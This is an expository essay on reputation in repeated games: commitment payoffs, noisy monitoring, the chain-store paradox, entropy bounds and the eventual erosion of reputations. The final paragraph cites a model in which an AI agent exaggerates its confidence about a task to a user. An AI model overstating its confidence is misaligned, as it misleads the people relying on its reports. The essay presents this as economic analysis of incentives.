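# Reputation as a substitute for commitment when conduct is observed with noise

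## How a record can stand in for a promise: the basic game

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. One of its older lessons is that a player can gain by giving up some freedom. For example, a seller who could not cheat would find more buyers than one who only promises not to. Contracts, deposits and laws can bind people in this way, but they leave many dealings uncovered. In those dealings, people trust a garage, a bank or a government because of how it has behaved. The theory of reputation studies how well a record of past conduct can substitute for a binding commitment. This is hardest to determine when outsiders see only noisy signs of the player's conduct, as when diners judge a cook's effort by one meal.

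Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, used a house sale to show how a bond can benefit the person it binds. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller won't believe that he refuses to go higher, since he would still gain by paying $19,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now costs him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, and a seller who sees the bet can only accept $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer thus gains by making one of his own choices worse. Schelling noted that the seller could get around the bet by finding the third party and offering a modest sum for the buyer's release.

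A player that cannot commit itself through a bet, law or contract can pledge its reputation, which Schelling thought "sometimes the only means" of commitment. A union that bargains with many plants can refuse a concession more convincingly than a union that bargains with one, because the other employers would ask for the same. An insurance company can threaten a lawsuit more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has later accidents to settle. The pledge works only if others learn both what the player undertook and what it then did. If "the outcome is inherently not observable, the device is unavailable". Schelling treated conduct as either observable or not. Most conduct is partly observable, and later theorists found a small game in which one can work out how well reputation works in such cases.

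### The product-choice game

A firm chooses high or low effort. A customer buys either a custom product or a standard one without first seeing the firm's choice. The payoffs below, with the firm's listed first, come from Mailath and Samuelson's *Reputations in Repeated Games* (2013).

| | Customer buys custom | Customer buys standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm makes low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

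Effort is costly, so the firm earns one more from low effort than from high effort whichever product the customer buys. It earns 3 instead of 2 if she buys the custom product, and 1 instead of 0 if she buys the standard one. She prefers the custom product only if the firm works hard on it. If she thinks the chance of high effort is *x*, the custom product is worth 3*x* to her and the standard product is worth 2*x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 + *x*. She therefore buys the custom product when *x* is at least one half.

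When the two meet only once, the game has a single Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The firm makes low effort, the customer buys standard, and each gets 1. If the firm could bind itself to high effort, and the customer could see that it had, she would buy custom, giving the firm 2 and herself 3. The firm's 2 is its commitment payoff, or Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would earn if it could publicly bind itself to its best action. A promise alone does not secure this payoff, because once the customer has bought custom the firm earns 3 by breaking the promise, and she can work that out beforehand.

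The firm could do slightly better if it could commit to a lottery over effort levels. If the lottery yielded high effort two times in three, the customer would still buy custom, and the firm would average 2⅓. As the probability of high effort falls towards one half, the firm's payoff rises towards 2½. Most of the literature sets lotteries aside and uses the payoff from committing to a single action as its benchmark, which here is 2.

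### Trust that rests on threats

Now suppose that the firm stays in business and meets a new customer every period. The firm is the long-lived player, and each customer is a short-lived player who buys once. She sees the public record of what came before and does what is best for her in that period. How much the firm cares about later customers depends on its discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. This is the weight the firm gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten periods away has about a third of the weight of one today. At δ = 0.99, it has about nine tenths, and economists would call such a firm patient. To keep total payoffs on the same scale as those in the table, they multiply the discounted sum by 1 − δ, so that a firm earning 2 in every period has a payoff of 2 overall.

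Under perfect monitoring, every customer can see exactly how much effort the firm made in each earlier period. Customers could buy custom as long as the firm has never made low effort, and buy standard forever after the first lapse. A firm that always works earns 2 per period. A firm that slacks gets 3 once and 1 in every later period, for a discounted average of 3(1 − δ) + δ = 3 − 2δ. Working is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more, so a fairly patient firm will work, and customers who expect this are right to buy custom.

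Many economists say that such a firm keeps up a good reputation, although everybody knows the firm's motives from the start and nobody learns anything about it. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach, because the word "reputation" only describes the equilibrium that the players happen to be in. The same game has another equilibrium in which the firm never works and customers always buy standard, and when the firm is patient enough, every payoff between 1 and 2 is possible too. The game that remains after a thousand periods of high effort is identical to the game on the first day, so customers could still expect low effort in the next period without contradicting anything in the firm's record.

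### What noise costs a firm whose motives everyone knows

Under imperfect monitoring, customers see only a noisy signal of the seller's action. *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007) gives the example of a restaurant whose diners cannot watch the kitchen but find out whether the meal was good. High effort produces a good meal with probability *p*, and low effort does so with a smaller probability *q*. Both probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so a diligent cook sometimes serves a bad meal and a careless one sometimes serves a good one.

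The threat of lost custom must now hang on bad meals, since diners have nothing else to go by, and it will sometimes fall on a cook who did nothing wrong. One can calculate what that costs. Slacking for one period gains the firm 1 and raises the chance of a bad signal by *p* − *q*. To deter it, a bad signal must cost the firm at least 1/(*p* − *q*) in later earnings, measured in units of one period's payoff. A firm that never slacks still gets a bad signal with probability 1 − *p*. Each period of high effort therefore carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*), and customers cannot make this up with extra rewards after good signals, because a firm already in its best equilibrium has nothing better to move up to. The most the firm can earn is

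max(1, 2 − (1 − *p*)/(*p* − *q*)).

The formula includes the 1 because the firm can always choose low effort and make standard sales. The discount factor no longer appears because patience lets a firm bear larger penalties but doesn't make undeserved ones less frequent.

| Chance of a good signal after high effort (*p*) | After low effort (*q*) | Penalty needed after a bad signal | Expected loss per period of high effort | Ceiling on the firm's payoff |
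|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect monitoring) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With clear signals the loss is small. At *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, the firm can still reach 1.875 of the 2 that a binding commitment would bring. With signals as poor as those in the last row, threats achieve nothing. Mailath and Samuelson point out that the only equilibrium outcome is then low effort in every period, whatever the discount factor. The record is still informative, since a good meal is twice as likely from a diligent cook as from a careless one, but a firm whose motives everyone knows cannot earn anything by it.

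### The chain-store paradox

Threats have another weakness when the game has a last period. The economist Reinhard Selten made it famous in 1978 with the story of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in each of its towns, one town after another. Kreps and Wilson (1982) set out the payoffs in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*. If a competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the chain store earns *a*, which is greater than 1. If it enters and the chain store shares the market, the competitor gets *b*, a number between 0 and 1, and the chain store gets 0. If the chain store fights, for example with a price war, it loses 1 and the competitor gets *b* − 1, which is also a loss. Each competitor sees everything that happened in the earlier towns.

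Selten's argument that the chain store will never fight starts from the last town. No later competitors remain to be frightened off, so the chain store will share the market there, and the last competitor, who knows this, will enter. A fight in the second-last town therefore can't change what happens in the last one, so the chain store shares there as well. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so every competitor enters and the chain store never fights. Common sense suggests instead that the chain store should fight the first few entrants to frighten off the others. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a line of 1,000 entrants. Suppose the first 100 have all entered and met a fight. According to the theory, the next one should still enter, even though the prediction that the chain store would share has just failed 100 times.

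Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, traced the problem to the assumption that the chain store's motives are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. A competitor who is already certain of the store's motives has nothing to learn about them, so past conduct doesn't help predict what the store will do next. Three papers in a single 1982 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, including Milgrom and Roberts's, addressed the problem by allowing a little doubt about motives.

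In Kreps and Wilson's version, competitors believe there is a small probability that the chain store is "tough", meaning that it would rather fight than share. Let *b* be one half, so that a competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is one half or less. If the chain store fights an entrant, the next competitor updates the probability of toughness. Because a tough store always fights, the new probability is the old one divided by the overall chance of a fight, which at least doubles it. A probability of one in a thousand can double only nine times, since a tenth doubling would take it past one. So only about ten competitors can take the risk of entering, however long the line, and they are the last ones in it. The earlier ones stay out because they expect even an ordinary chain store to fight while it still has so many towns to protect.

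Near the end, an ordinary chain store sometimes bluffs. Suppose three towns remain and competitors put the chance that the chain store is tough at one in ten. In equilibrium an ordinary chain store fights with probability ⅓, so the overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4, which is low enough that the competitor enters. If the chain store then fights, the chance that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4, or ¼. If it shares the market, everyone knows it is not tough and all the remaining competitors enter. With the same one-in-ten chance at the start, every competitor before the last three stays out. As the number of towns grows, the chain store's average earnings approach *a* per town if competitors initially see any chance that it is tough, and stay at 0 if they see none.

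In Milgrom and Roberts's model, the established firm certainly loses by fighting, but competitors allow a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of always fighting. They also showed that the argument holds even if every competitor knows the firm's motives, as long as those motives are not common knowledge. The third paper, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982), applied the idea to a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. With a known last round, the theory predicts betrayal throughout, yet people in experiments commonly cooperate for a good while. In the paper's model, there is a small probability that one player mechanically follows tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the other's previous move. The number of rounds with any betrayal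 then has an upper limit that depends on the size of that probability and not on the length of the game.

### Doubt about the firm, and one step of learning

The same doubt can enter the product-choice game if customers believe that the firm may be one of two types. The normal type has the payoffs in the table and maximises its own payoff over time. The commitment type makes high effort in every period whatever happens, perhaps because some technology or habit leaves it no other option. From here on, the firm's reputation means the probability that customers give to its being the commitment type, which they work out from its track record, the public history of signals. Mailath and Samuelson call this the adverse selection approach, after the economists' term for dealings in which one side has private knowledge of its own type. Past and future are now linked whichever equilibrium the players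 are in, because conduct is evidence about type.

Bayes' rule gives the size of each step. Suppose the firm's reputation is 0.2, that customers expect the normal type to slack, and that *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. The firm produces a good signal. A commitment type would have done so with probability 0.9 and a normal type with probability 0.1, so the new reputation is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

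One good meal raises the firm's reputation above one half, the level at which customers buy custom. A bad meal would have lowered it to about 0.03. With the poorer signals, *p* = 2/3 and *q* = 1/3, one good meal raises the reputation only from 0.2 to 1/3. A second good meal raises it to exactly 1/2, and a third good meal to 2/3. Each bad meal cancels one good one.

How much a signal changes the firm's reputation also depends on what customers expect of the normal type. If they think it works hard half the time, a good signal at *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 raises the reputation from 0.2 to only 0.31, because a normal firm would often produce that signal too. These customers already put the chance of high effort at 0.6 and were buying custom before the signal came. Customers who are unwilling to buy custom must expect a lot of slacking, so a good signal moves their beliefs most.

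The effect of reputation depends heavily on which types customers consider possible. Mailath notes that adding a type that always makes low effort barely changes the set of equilibria. Kreps and colleagues found something similar in their own game, where betrayal in every round remains the only equilibrium if the sole doubt is whether one of the two players enjoys mutual cooperation. Wolitzky adds that a theorist who can choose the type to suit the result can obtain a wide range of outcomes, which made the early successes seem to depend on the modeller's choice. In *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, Levine and Fudenberg (1989) answered much of this worry by proving that a very patient player earns close to its commitment payoff or more in every equilibrium, provided its counterparts give some chance, however small, to the type that always plays the best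 commitment action. Mailath reports that a patient enough firm is also guaranteed a payoff of nearly 2 under noisy signals, which is more than the 1.875 or the 1 that it could reach if everyone knew its motives, although the doubt about its motives that makes this gain possible fades in the long run.

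## The view that a patient player can earn the full value of commitment

When customers know the firm's motives and can see its effort, a patient firm in the product-choice game may earn anything from 1 to 2, depending on what everyone expects. If customers instead think there is some chance that the firm is a commitment type that always works hard, Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 theorem guarantees a patient firm almost 2 or more. Economists call this kind of floor on the long-lived player's payoff a reputation bound, and it holds in every equilibrium.

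Earlier writers had solved their games move by move, which becomes unmanageable when customers think the firm could be any of many types. Levine and Fudenberg instead worked out what the normal firm would earn if it copied the commitment type forever. In an equilibrium nobody can gain by switching strategies, so they could show that the firm must earn at least that much without working out what it actually does.

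### Counting the surprises

Suppose first that monitoring is perfect and the firm makes high effort in every period. A customer is willing to buy custom if she thinks the chance of high effort is at least *c*, which is one half in this game, so a customer who buys standard must think the chance is *c* or less. When she and later customers then see high effort, Bayes' rule divides the firm's reputation by the probability she had given to high effort, because the commitment type was certain to make it. The reputation therefore grows by a factor of at least 1/*c* each time a customer buys standard. In other periods it rises by less or stays the same.

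A probability cannot exceed 1, so the surprises must run out. If the reputation starts at μ, then after *K* surprises it is at least μ/*c*ᴷ, and the number of surprises can be no larger than

log μ / log *c*.

If the prior is 1% and *c* is one half, the reputation can double six times, from 0.01 to 0.64, but a seventh doubling would take it past 1. So at most six customers will ever buy the standard product from a firm that always works hard. In the worst case they are the first six, and the firm earns 0 from each of them and 2 from every later customer. Its discounted average is then 2δ⁶, which is 1.06 at δ = 0.9, 1.88 at 0.99 and 1.99 at 0.999.

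The prior matters little because it affects the maximum number of surprises only through its logarithm. If customers think the chance of the commitment type is one in a million, they can be surprised at most 19 times, and the floor is still 1.65 at δ = 0.99 and 1.96 at δ = 0.999. Wolitzky points out that the order of the two limits still matters, because for a fixed discount factor the floor disappears as the prior shrinks towards zero. But the shortfall is roughly proportional to (1 − δ) times the logarithm of the prior, so the prior can be far smaller than 1 − δ without lowering the floor much.

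The customers in this argument need not come to believe that they face the commitment type. They may instead come to think that a normal firm would work hard too, in which case they learn nothing about the firm's type from further high effort but buy the custom product anyway. Wolitzky also notes that the proof doesn't require full equilibrium, only that customers respond sensibly to some strategy a normal firm might follow and that the firm responds sensibly to them.

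### Noisy signals

The counting argument no longer works when customers see only signals, because a diligent firm's reputation can then fall. With the poorest signals of the previous section, where a good meal has probability 2/3 after high effort and 1/3 after low effort, a good meal raises a reputation of 0.2 to 1/3 and a bad meal lowers it to 1/9. A cook who always makes a high effort serves a good meal two times in three, so the reputation averages 0.26 after the next meal. It tends to rise, but it can fall and double again many times.

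*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine 2008, a reprint of their 1992 article) covers this case. Its proof uses martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value is constrained by their present value. If the firm always copies the commitment type, then with high probability there are only a limited number of periods in which customers expect signals noticeably different from those that high effort produces. The limit does not depend on the discount factor, so these periods have little effect on the average payoff of a sufficiently patient firm.

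The theorem needs identification, the condition that different actions produce different long-run frequencies of signals. Without it, a customer could observe signals forever and still not know which action the long-lived player was taking. Given identification, Fudenberg and Levine derive lower and upper bounds on the long-lived player's payoff. As the discount factor approaches 1, both bounds converge to the most that player could earn by publicly committing to any strategy, including a randomized one.

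### Gossner's proof

The martingale argument shows that the number of bad periods is finite but gives little feel for its size. Gossner (2011), in *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation*, obtained explicit bounds with relative entropy, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. If outcomes *x* really follow the distribution *f* and an observer forecasts them with *g*, the relative entropy is

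D(*f* ‖ *g*) = Σ *f*(*x*) log( *f*(*x*) / *g*(*x*) ),

with natural logarithms. It is zero when the forecast is right and positive otherwise. A diner who expects good meals half the time from a cook who serves them two times in three makes an error of

2/3 × log(4/3) + 1/3 × log(2/3) ≈ 0.057

per meal. The number has a concrete meaning. Over 100 meals these errors add up to 5.7, so the record is typically almost 300 times as likely under the correct forecast as under hers (e to the power 5.7).

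The proof, as Mailath and Samuelson present it, starts from the fact that customers' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Customers forecast the whole public record by putting weight μ on what the commitment type would produce and weight 1 − μ on what they think a normal firm would produce. They therefore give every possible string of meals at least μ times its probability under the commitment type. If the firm copies that type, the true probability of any string is at most 1/μ times the probability customers gave it. The logarithm of that ratio is then at most −log μ, and so is its average, which measures the customers' total error in forecasting the record. This limit holds however long the record is, and if μ is 1% it is 4.6.

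The chain rule splits the error on a whole record into errors on single periods. The probability of a string of signals is the product of each signal's probability given the signals before it, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The error on the whole record is therefore the sum of the expected errors in forecasting each signal from the earlier ones. This sum stays below −log μ for records of every length, so the expected errors of all the customers who will ever come add up to no more than 4.6. The proof assumes nothing about the normal firm's strategy, so the bound holds in every equilibrium.

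The firm loses a custom sale only when a customer's prediction error is large. A diner buys the standard product only if she puts the chance of high effort at one half or less, in which case she expects a good meal with probability at most one half. The true probability is 2/3, so her error is at least the 0.057 calculated above. This is the critical entropy, the smallest error that can lead a customer to choose the standard product. Dividing 4.6 by 0.057 gives about 81, so a cook who always works can expect to lose no more than about 81 custom sales in all. Under perfect monitoring the critical entropy is log 2, or 0.69, and the same division gives 6.6, consistent with the six customers in the counting proof.

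The last step turns errors into payoffs. A customer with no error buys custom and the firm earns 2. A customer whose error reaches the critical entropy may buy standard, and the firm earns 0. Gossner's method draws a straight line between these two points, which never lies above the firm's actual payoff. Early errors do the most damage because the firm discounts later ones, and the worst case is that all 4.6 units of error come at once, at the start. The discounted average error is then (1 − δ) × (−log μ), and reading the line at that point gives the floor:

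2 − 2 × (1 − δ) × (−log μ) / (critical entropy),

or 0 if the expression is negative. The table gives the results for a 1% prior and the four pairs of signal probabilities whose known-type ceilings the previous section calculated.

| Chance of a good signal after high and low effort | Critical entropy | Most custom sales a diligent firm can expect to lose | Floor at δ = 0.99 | Floor at δ = 0.999 | Floor at δ = 0.9999 | Ceiling if customers know the firm's motives |
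|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.693 | 6.6 | 1.867 | 1.987 | 1.999 | 2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 12.5 | 1.750 | 1.975 | 1.997 | 1.875 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.116 | 39.6 | 1.208 | 1.921 | 1.992 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.057 | 81.3 | 0.374 | 1.837 | 1.984 | 1 |

In the top row, the entropy floor at δ = 0.99 is slightly below the 1.88 from counting, mainly because the formula does not round 6.6 down to six whole customers. In the bottom row, the floor of 0.37 at δ = 0.99 is uninformative, since a firm can always earn 1 by slacking. With signals that poor, the floor exceeds 1 only when δ is above about 0.994.

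Whether real firms are that patient depends on how often customers come. Suppose a firm gives next year's earnings 95% of the weight of this year's. If it serves one new customer a day, its discount factor from one customer to the next is about 0.9999, and the floor with the poorest signals is about 1.98. If it serves one a month, the discount factor is about 0.996 and the floor is about 1.31. A plumber may therefore gain much more from a good record than a wedding planner with equally good intentions and equally noisy results, because the plumber sees new customers more often.

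These floors describe the worst equilibrium, so a firm may do much better. In *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games*, Dalkıran and Yüksel (2016) derived a refined floor for a fixed discount factor using a different mathematical method. In their game, each short-lived player sees a noisy signal of the current period's effort before choosing, as when a supervisor inspects a consultant's work and then decides whether to recommend a bonus. As the discount factor approaches 1, their floor coincides with those of Gossner and of Fudenberg and Levine. They also proved that equilibrium payoffs in their game vary continuously with the short-lived players' initial beliefs.

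### Noise lowers the floor and raises the gain

In every floor column, the guarantee gets weaker as the signals get worse. Worse signals also lower the ceiling on what a firm could earn if everyone knew its motives, and at discount factors of 0.999 and above the ceiling falls much further than the floor. Levine and Fudenberg (1994), in *Efficiency and Observability with Long-Run and Short-Run Players*, showed that the best equilibrium payoff of a long-lived player with known motives is generally higher when others observe its actions. At δ = 0.9999 with the poorest signals, doubt about the firm's type guarantees it at least 1.98, whereas without that doubt it could earn no more than 1. With perfect signals the ceiling is already 2, and doubt only rules out the bad equilibria below it.

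A firm that relies on threats loses from the noise in every period, however patient it is, whereas a firm that relies on customers' doubt about its type loses only while they are learning. Worse signals lengthen the learning and raise the number of lost sales in the table from about 7 to about 81, but the total stays finite, so the average loss per period is small for a patient firm. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, stress that a normal firm with noisy signals can therefore do strictly better in every equilibrium of the game with doubt than in the best equilibrium of the game without it.

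The firm can do better still if customers allow for a type that randomizes between high and low effort. In the previous section, a firm that could commit to high effort with probability two-thirds earned 2⅓. If customers give that type some probability, copying it secures nearly 2⅓ as δ approaches 1. If they allow for enough such types, including some that choose high effort only slightly more than half the time, the limit approaches 2½. But learning takes longer, because these types are harder to tell from a firm that chooses high effort half the time. With the poorest signals, the critical entropy for the two-thirds type is only 0.006, about a ninth of the value for steady high effort. With a 1% prior on each type, imitating the two-thirds type guarantees 0.84 at δ = 0.999, against 1.84 for steady high effort. At δ = 0.9999, it guarantees 2.18, against 1.98 for steady high effort.

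### What the firm earns and what the firm does

The theorem implies that a firm must earn at least what it would get by copying the commitment type, but the firm may earn that amount in some other way. Li and Pei (2021), in *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, measured how much freedom this gives a patient player under perfect monitoring. They calculated the discounted frequency of the commitment action, which is the share of periods in which the player takes it, with earlier periods counting for more.

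In the product-choice game with the payoffs used here, Li and Pei's formula gives one third as the lowest frequency of hard work. Suppose that in some periods the firm works hard with probability one half, just enough to make custom purchases acceptable, and averages 2½. In the remaining periods it slacks, customers buy standard, and it earns 1. To average 2 overall, it must mix in this way in two thirds of the periods, so it works hard one third of the time. Li and Pei proved that when the firm is patient enough, every frequency from one third to 1 can arise in some equilibrium, and no lower frequency can. This holds whatever positive probability customers initially gave to the commitment type.

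Customers' payoffs vary widely across this range. Each customer gets 3 when the firm always works, but they average about 1⅓ when it works a third of the time in the way just described. The firm earns 2 in both cases. A reputation that gives the firm its full commitment value may therefore leave customers little better off than they would be with no reputation in the market, where each gets 1.

Li and Pei concluded from the formula that a regulator who wants more effort, and who fears the worst equilibrium, should subsidise the standard product or tax the custom one. Customers then need a higher chance of high effort before they will buy custom. If they need a chance of at least 0.6, the lowest frequency of high effort rises from one third to about 0.43. In the chain-store game, a small subsidy to competitors makes the established firm fight more often in the worst equilibrium, but a large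 one makes entry worthwhile even when a fight is certain, and the firm then stops fighting altogether.

All these results also concern the payoff counted from the start of the game, so they imply little about the distant future, when a reputation built under noise fades.

### What the bound needs

Customers who give the commitment type zero probability will never come to believe in it, whatever record they see. In Gossner's formula, −log μ is then infinite, so it gives no useful lower bound on the patient player's payoff. If the probability is positive, the bound depends on the customers' beliefs only through the probability they give to the type being copied. Mailath and Samuelson note that customers may give much more weight to other types, including bizarre ones, without affecting the bound.

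The firm benefits only if customers allow for a type worth imitating. If they allow only for a firm that works hard 40% of the time, a normal firm that imitates it will convince them to buy standard and will earn 0.6 per period, less than the 1 it could get by slacking openly. Imitating a type that works hard 60% of the time would earn it close to 2.4. The theorem does not explain why customers consider such types possible. But it requires only that they give the type some positive probability, which can be so small that ruling the type out completely seems the stranger assumption.

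Customers may also care about more than effort. Wolitzky describes work by the economist Harry Pei on a restaurant whose guests want a cook who is both talented and hard-working. Steady effort convinces them that the effort will continue, but not necessarily that the cook is talented. Pei showed that in general the long-lived player then loses its guarantee. The guarantee still holds under certain conditions, which the product-choice game with unknown quality meets. In that game, customers have two options and higher effort is also evidence of higher talent.

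The firm must also survive the learning period. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) considers games that the players' own actions can end for good, as when a central bank is toppled. In such games, play may be expected to end long before the counterparts stop being surprised. Patience then no longer makes the early losses negligible, and without strong assumptions about how exit happens, almost any outcome becomes possible again. In the example above, a restaurant with poor signals may have to lose around 81 custom sales before its record protects it, so the bound does not help a restaurant that can survive losing only 30.

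Finally, the argument relies on short-lived counterparts, who respond to what they expect today. A long-lived counterpart also has to consider how the other player would react if it changed its own behaviour. According to Wolitzky, it could suspect that the player will act well only until trusted and then turn hostile. Good conduct before that point cannot refute this suspicion, because the counterpart has not yet shown the trust that would trigger the hostility. Noise can help because, when every signal is possible after every action, the counterpart eventually sees how the player behaves after all kinds of signals and so learns the whole strategy. A player who is much more patient than its counterpart can then secure its commitment payoff again.

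Two equally patient players may fail to earn the full value of commitment even when they want the same thing. Wolitzky gives a game in which both players earn 1 if they both choose a particular action and 0 otherwise, and each may be a type committed to that action. If the chance of such types is small and the players are patient enough, the game has an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing.

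### A reputation for keeping one's word

The commitment types discussed so far always repeat one action, which suits a cook better than a business whose costs change weekly. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020), in *A Reputation for Honesty*, asked what a player can gain from a reputation for doing what it announces. One of their motivating examples is the investment bank First Boston, which broke a promise of high bonuses in the early 1990s and lost key staff to its rival Merrill Lynch.

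In their example, a firm learns its costs at the start of each period, but customers don't. The payoffs are below, with the firm's listed first.

| | Customer trusts the firm | Customer does not |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort when costs are low** | 1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **High effort when costs are high** | −1, 2 | −3, 0 |
| **Low effort at either cost** | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The best commitment is high effort when costs are low and low effort when they are high. If costs are low 80% of the time, this commitment earns the firm 0.8 on average. A reputation for constant high effort can be worth only 0.6, because the firm must then exert high effort at a loss whenever costs are high.

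Now suppose the firm announces its intended effort after it sees its costs. Customers believe that it may be an honest type, which chooses its announcements to suit itself but always keeps them, or an opportunist, which may break them. Later customers see only whether the firm kept its word in each past period. Even a patient firm is not certain to earn its 0.8 by announcing truthfully. Fudenberg and colleagues found an equilibrium in which both types earn 0. Everyone expects the firm to announce low effort and then make low effort. Customers take an announcement of high effort as a sign of an opportunist and don't trust it, so even the honest firm has no reason to make one. Its perfect record of kept promises doesn't help, because customers expect an opportunist to have kept the same promises of low effort.

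A little uncertainty about what the firm can do removes this trap. Suppose the firm can occasionally make only high effort, perhaps because a regulator is inspecting it, or only low effort, perhaps because a lone contractor is ill. An honest firm must then sometimes announce each level of effort, so no announcement can prove that a firm is an opportunist, and each one changes customers' beliefs by only a limited amount. Gossner's argument then applies to promises as it did to effort. Whenever customers doubt an announcement and the firm keeps it, the firm's reputation for honesty rises noticeably, so the expected number of such periods has a limit that does not depend on the discount factor. If each of the two restrictions occurs 1% of the time and costs are low 80% of the time, a patient firm of either type earns at least about 0.78 in every equilibrium.

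The result allows the firm's costs and its customers' needs to change over time, so a reputation for keeping its word is more adaptable than a reputation for a single action. The proof lets customers learn whether the firm kept its word in each earlier period, but they can see what it promised and did in only a limited number of those periods. Fudenberg and colleagues think this fits retail markets in developing economies, where nobody keeps detailed records of a seller's claims but people hear which sellers can be trusted.

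## The view that reputations built under noise wear away

A patient firm that copies the commitment type forever is sure of a high payoff, but it can usually do better. If customers see only noisy signals, the firm can work hard nearly all the time, slack occasionally, and lose almost no business. But each lapse leaves slight evidence in its track record, and Cripps and colleagues proved that this evidence accumulates. If the firm is in fact the normal type, customers eventually learn this in every equilibrium, however patient the firm is.

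Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) gives an early example from finance. Insiders and market gurus can profit by making misleading announcements about an asset. Even an honest adviser's information is noisy, so a wrong forecast may be an honest mistake, and opportunists can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out". Cripps and colleagues point out that the opportunist still reveals its type in the long run, at least in equilibria where play depends only on the current reputation. Both can be true because investors' belief in the adviser's honesty can shrink towards zero without reaching it after any finite number of forecasts.

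### The theorem and its conditions

The basic version has the same setting as the payoff guarantee, in which one long-lived player of uncertain type faces a sequence of short-lived players. The noisy product-choice game meets all four of the theorem's conditions.

- **Full support.** Every signal can occur after every action, as good and bad meals can.
- **Identification.** As with the payoff guarantee, the frequencies of the signals must reveal the action. Formally, if each action has a column listing the probabilities of its signals, the columns must be linearly independent. Two effort levels with different chances of a good meal pass this test. Three effort levels fail it if diners report only "good" or "bad", because medium effort could then look just like a mixture of high and low effort.
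- **A unique best reply.** Counterparts have only one best response to the commitment action. A customer who is certain of high effort does best to buy custom.
- **No one-shot equilibrium.** The commitment action and the best reply to it are not an equilibrium of the game played once. A firm whose customer buys custom does better by slacking.

Under these conditions, a normal player's reputation tends to zero with probability 1 in every Nash equilibrium, for any discount factor below 1 and any starting reputation below 1. Cripps and colleagues extended the result to games with many possible commitment types, and to types whose actions vary with the public record, as long as the type's rule does not eventually become equilibrium play.

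### Why doubt cannot survive

The proof starts from the fact that customers cannot expect their beliefs to drift in a particular direction. With the poorest signals (2/3 and 1/3), if customers expect a normal firm to slack, the next meal moves a reputation of 0.2 to either 1/3 or 1/9. They put the chance of a good meal at 0.4, so the average of the two results, weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, is still 0.2. The reputation is therefore a martingale under their beliefs, and a martingale confined between 0 and 1 must converge. If the firm really is normal and slacks, good meals come only a third of the time and the reputation averages 0.185 after the next meal, so it drifts downwards, though customers cannot know that in advance.

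Imagine that the reputation of a normal firm settles at 0.3 and not at zero. New signals have then stopped changing customers' minds, which can happen only if both types produce each signal equally often. By identification, customers must expect both types to take the same action. Cripps and colleagues express this as a product that tends to zero:

reputation × (1 − reputation) × (gap between the commitment action and what customers expect of a normal firm).

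The middle factor cannot go to zero when the firm is normal, because customers cannot become certain of something false from the record. So either the reputation or the gap in behaviour must go to zero.

If the gap vanishes, customers expect high effort from both types and buy custom. Eventually they are so sure of high effort that they will keep buying custom for a long time, however the next few meals turn out. The firm sees the same public record as its customers, so it can work out what they believe. A normal firm would then slack, because it gains 1 today and any loss of custom orders would come so late that discounting makes it negligible. Customers can follow this reasoning too, so they cannot keep expecting high effort from a normal firm. This contradicts the assumption that doubt survives.

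The reasoning is shortest in equilibria where play depends only on the firm's current reputation. If customers were certain that a normal firm would work hard today, they would learn nothing about its type from today's meal. Tomorrow's customer would treat the firm the same whether the meal was good or bad, so the firm would have no reason to work. A normal firm must therefore slack with some probability in every period, and every meal is some evidence about its type. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) found the same mechanism in a two-period model of an AI agent that reports how confident it is before doing a task for a user. Honest reporting is never an equilibrium there, because a user who expected it would treat a failure as an honest mistake, and the agent could then safely exaggerate.

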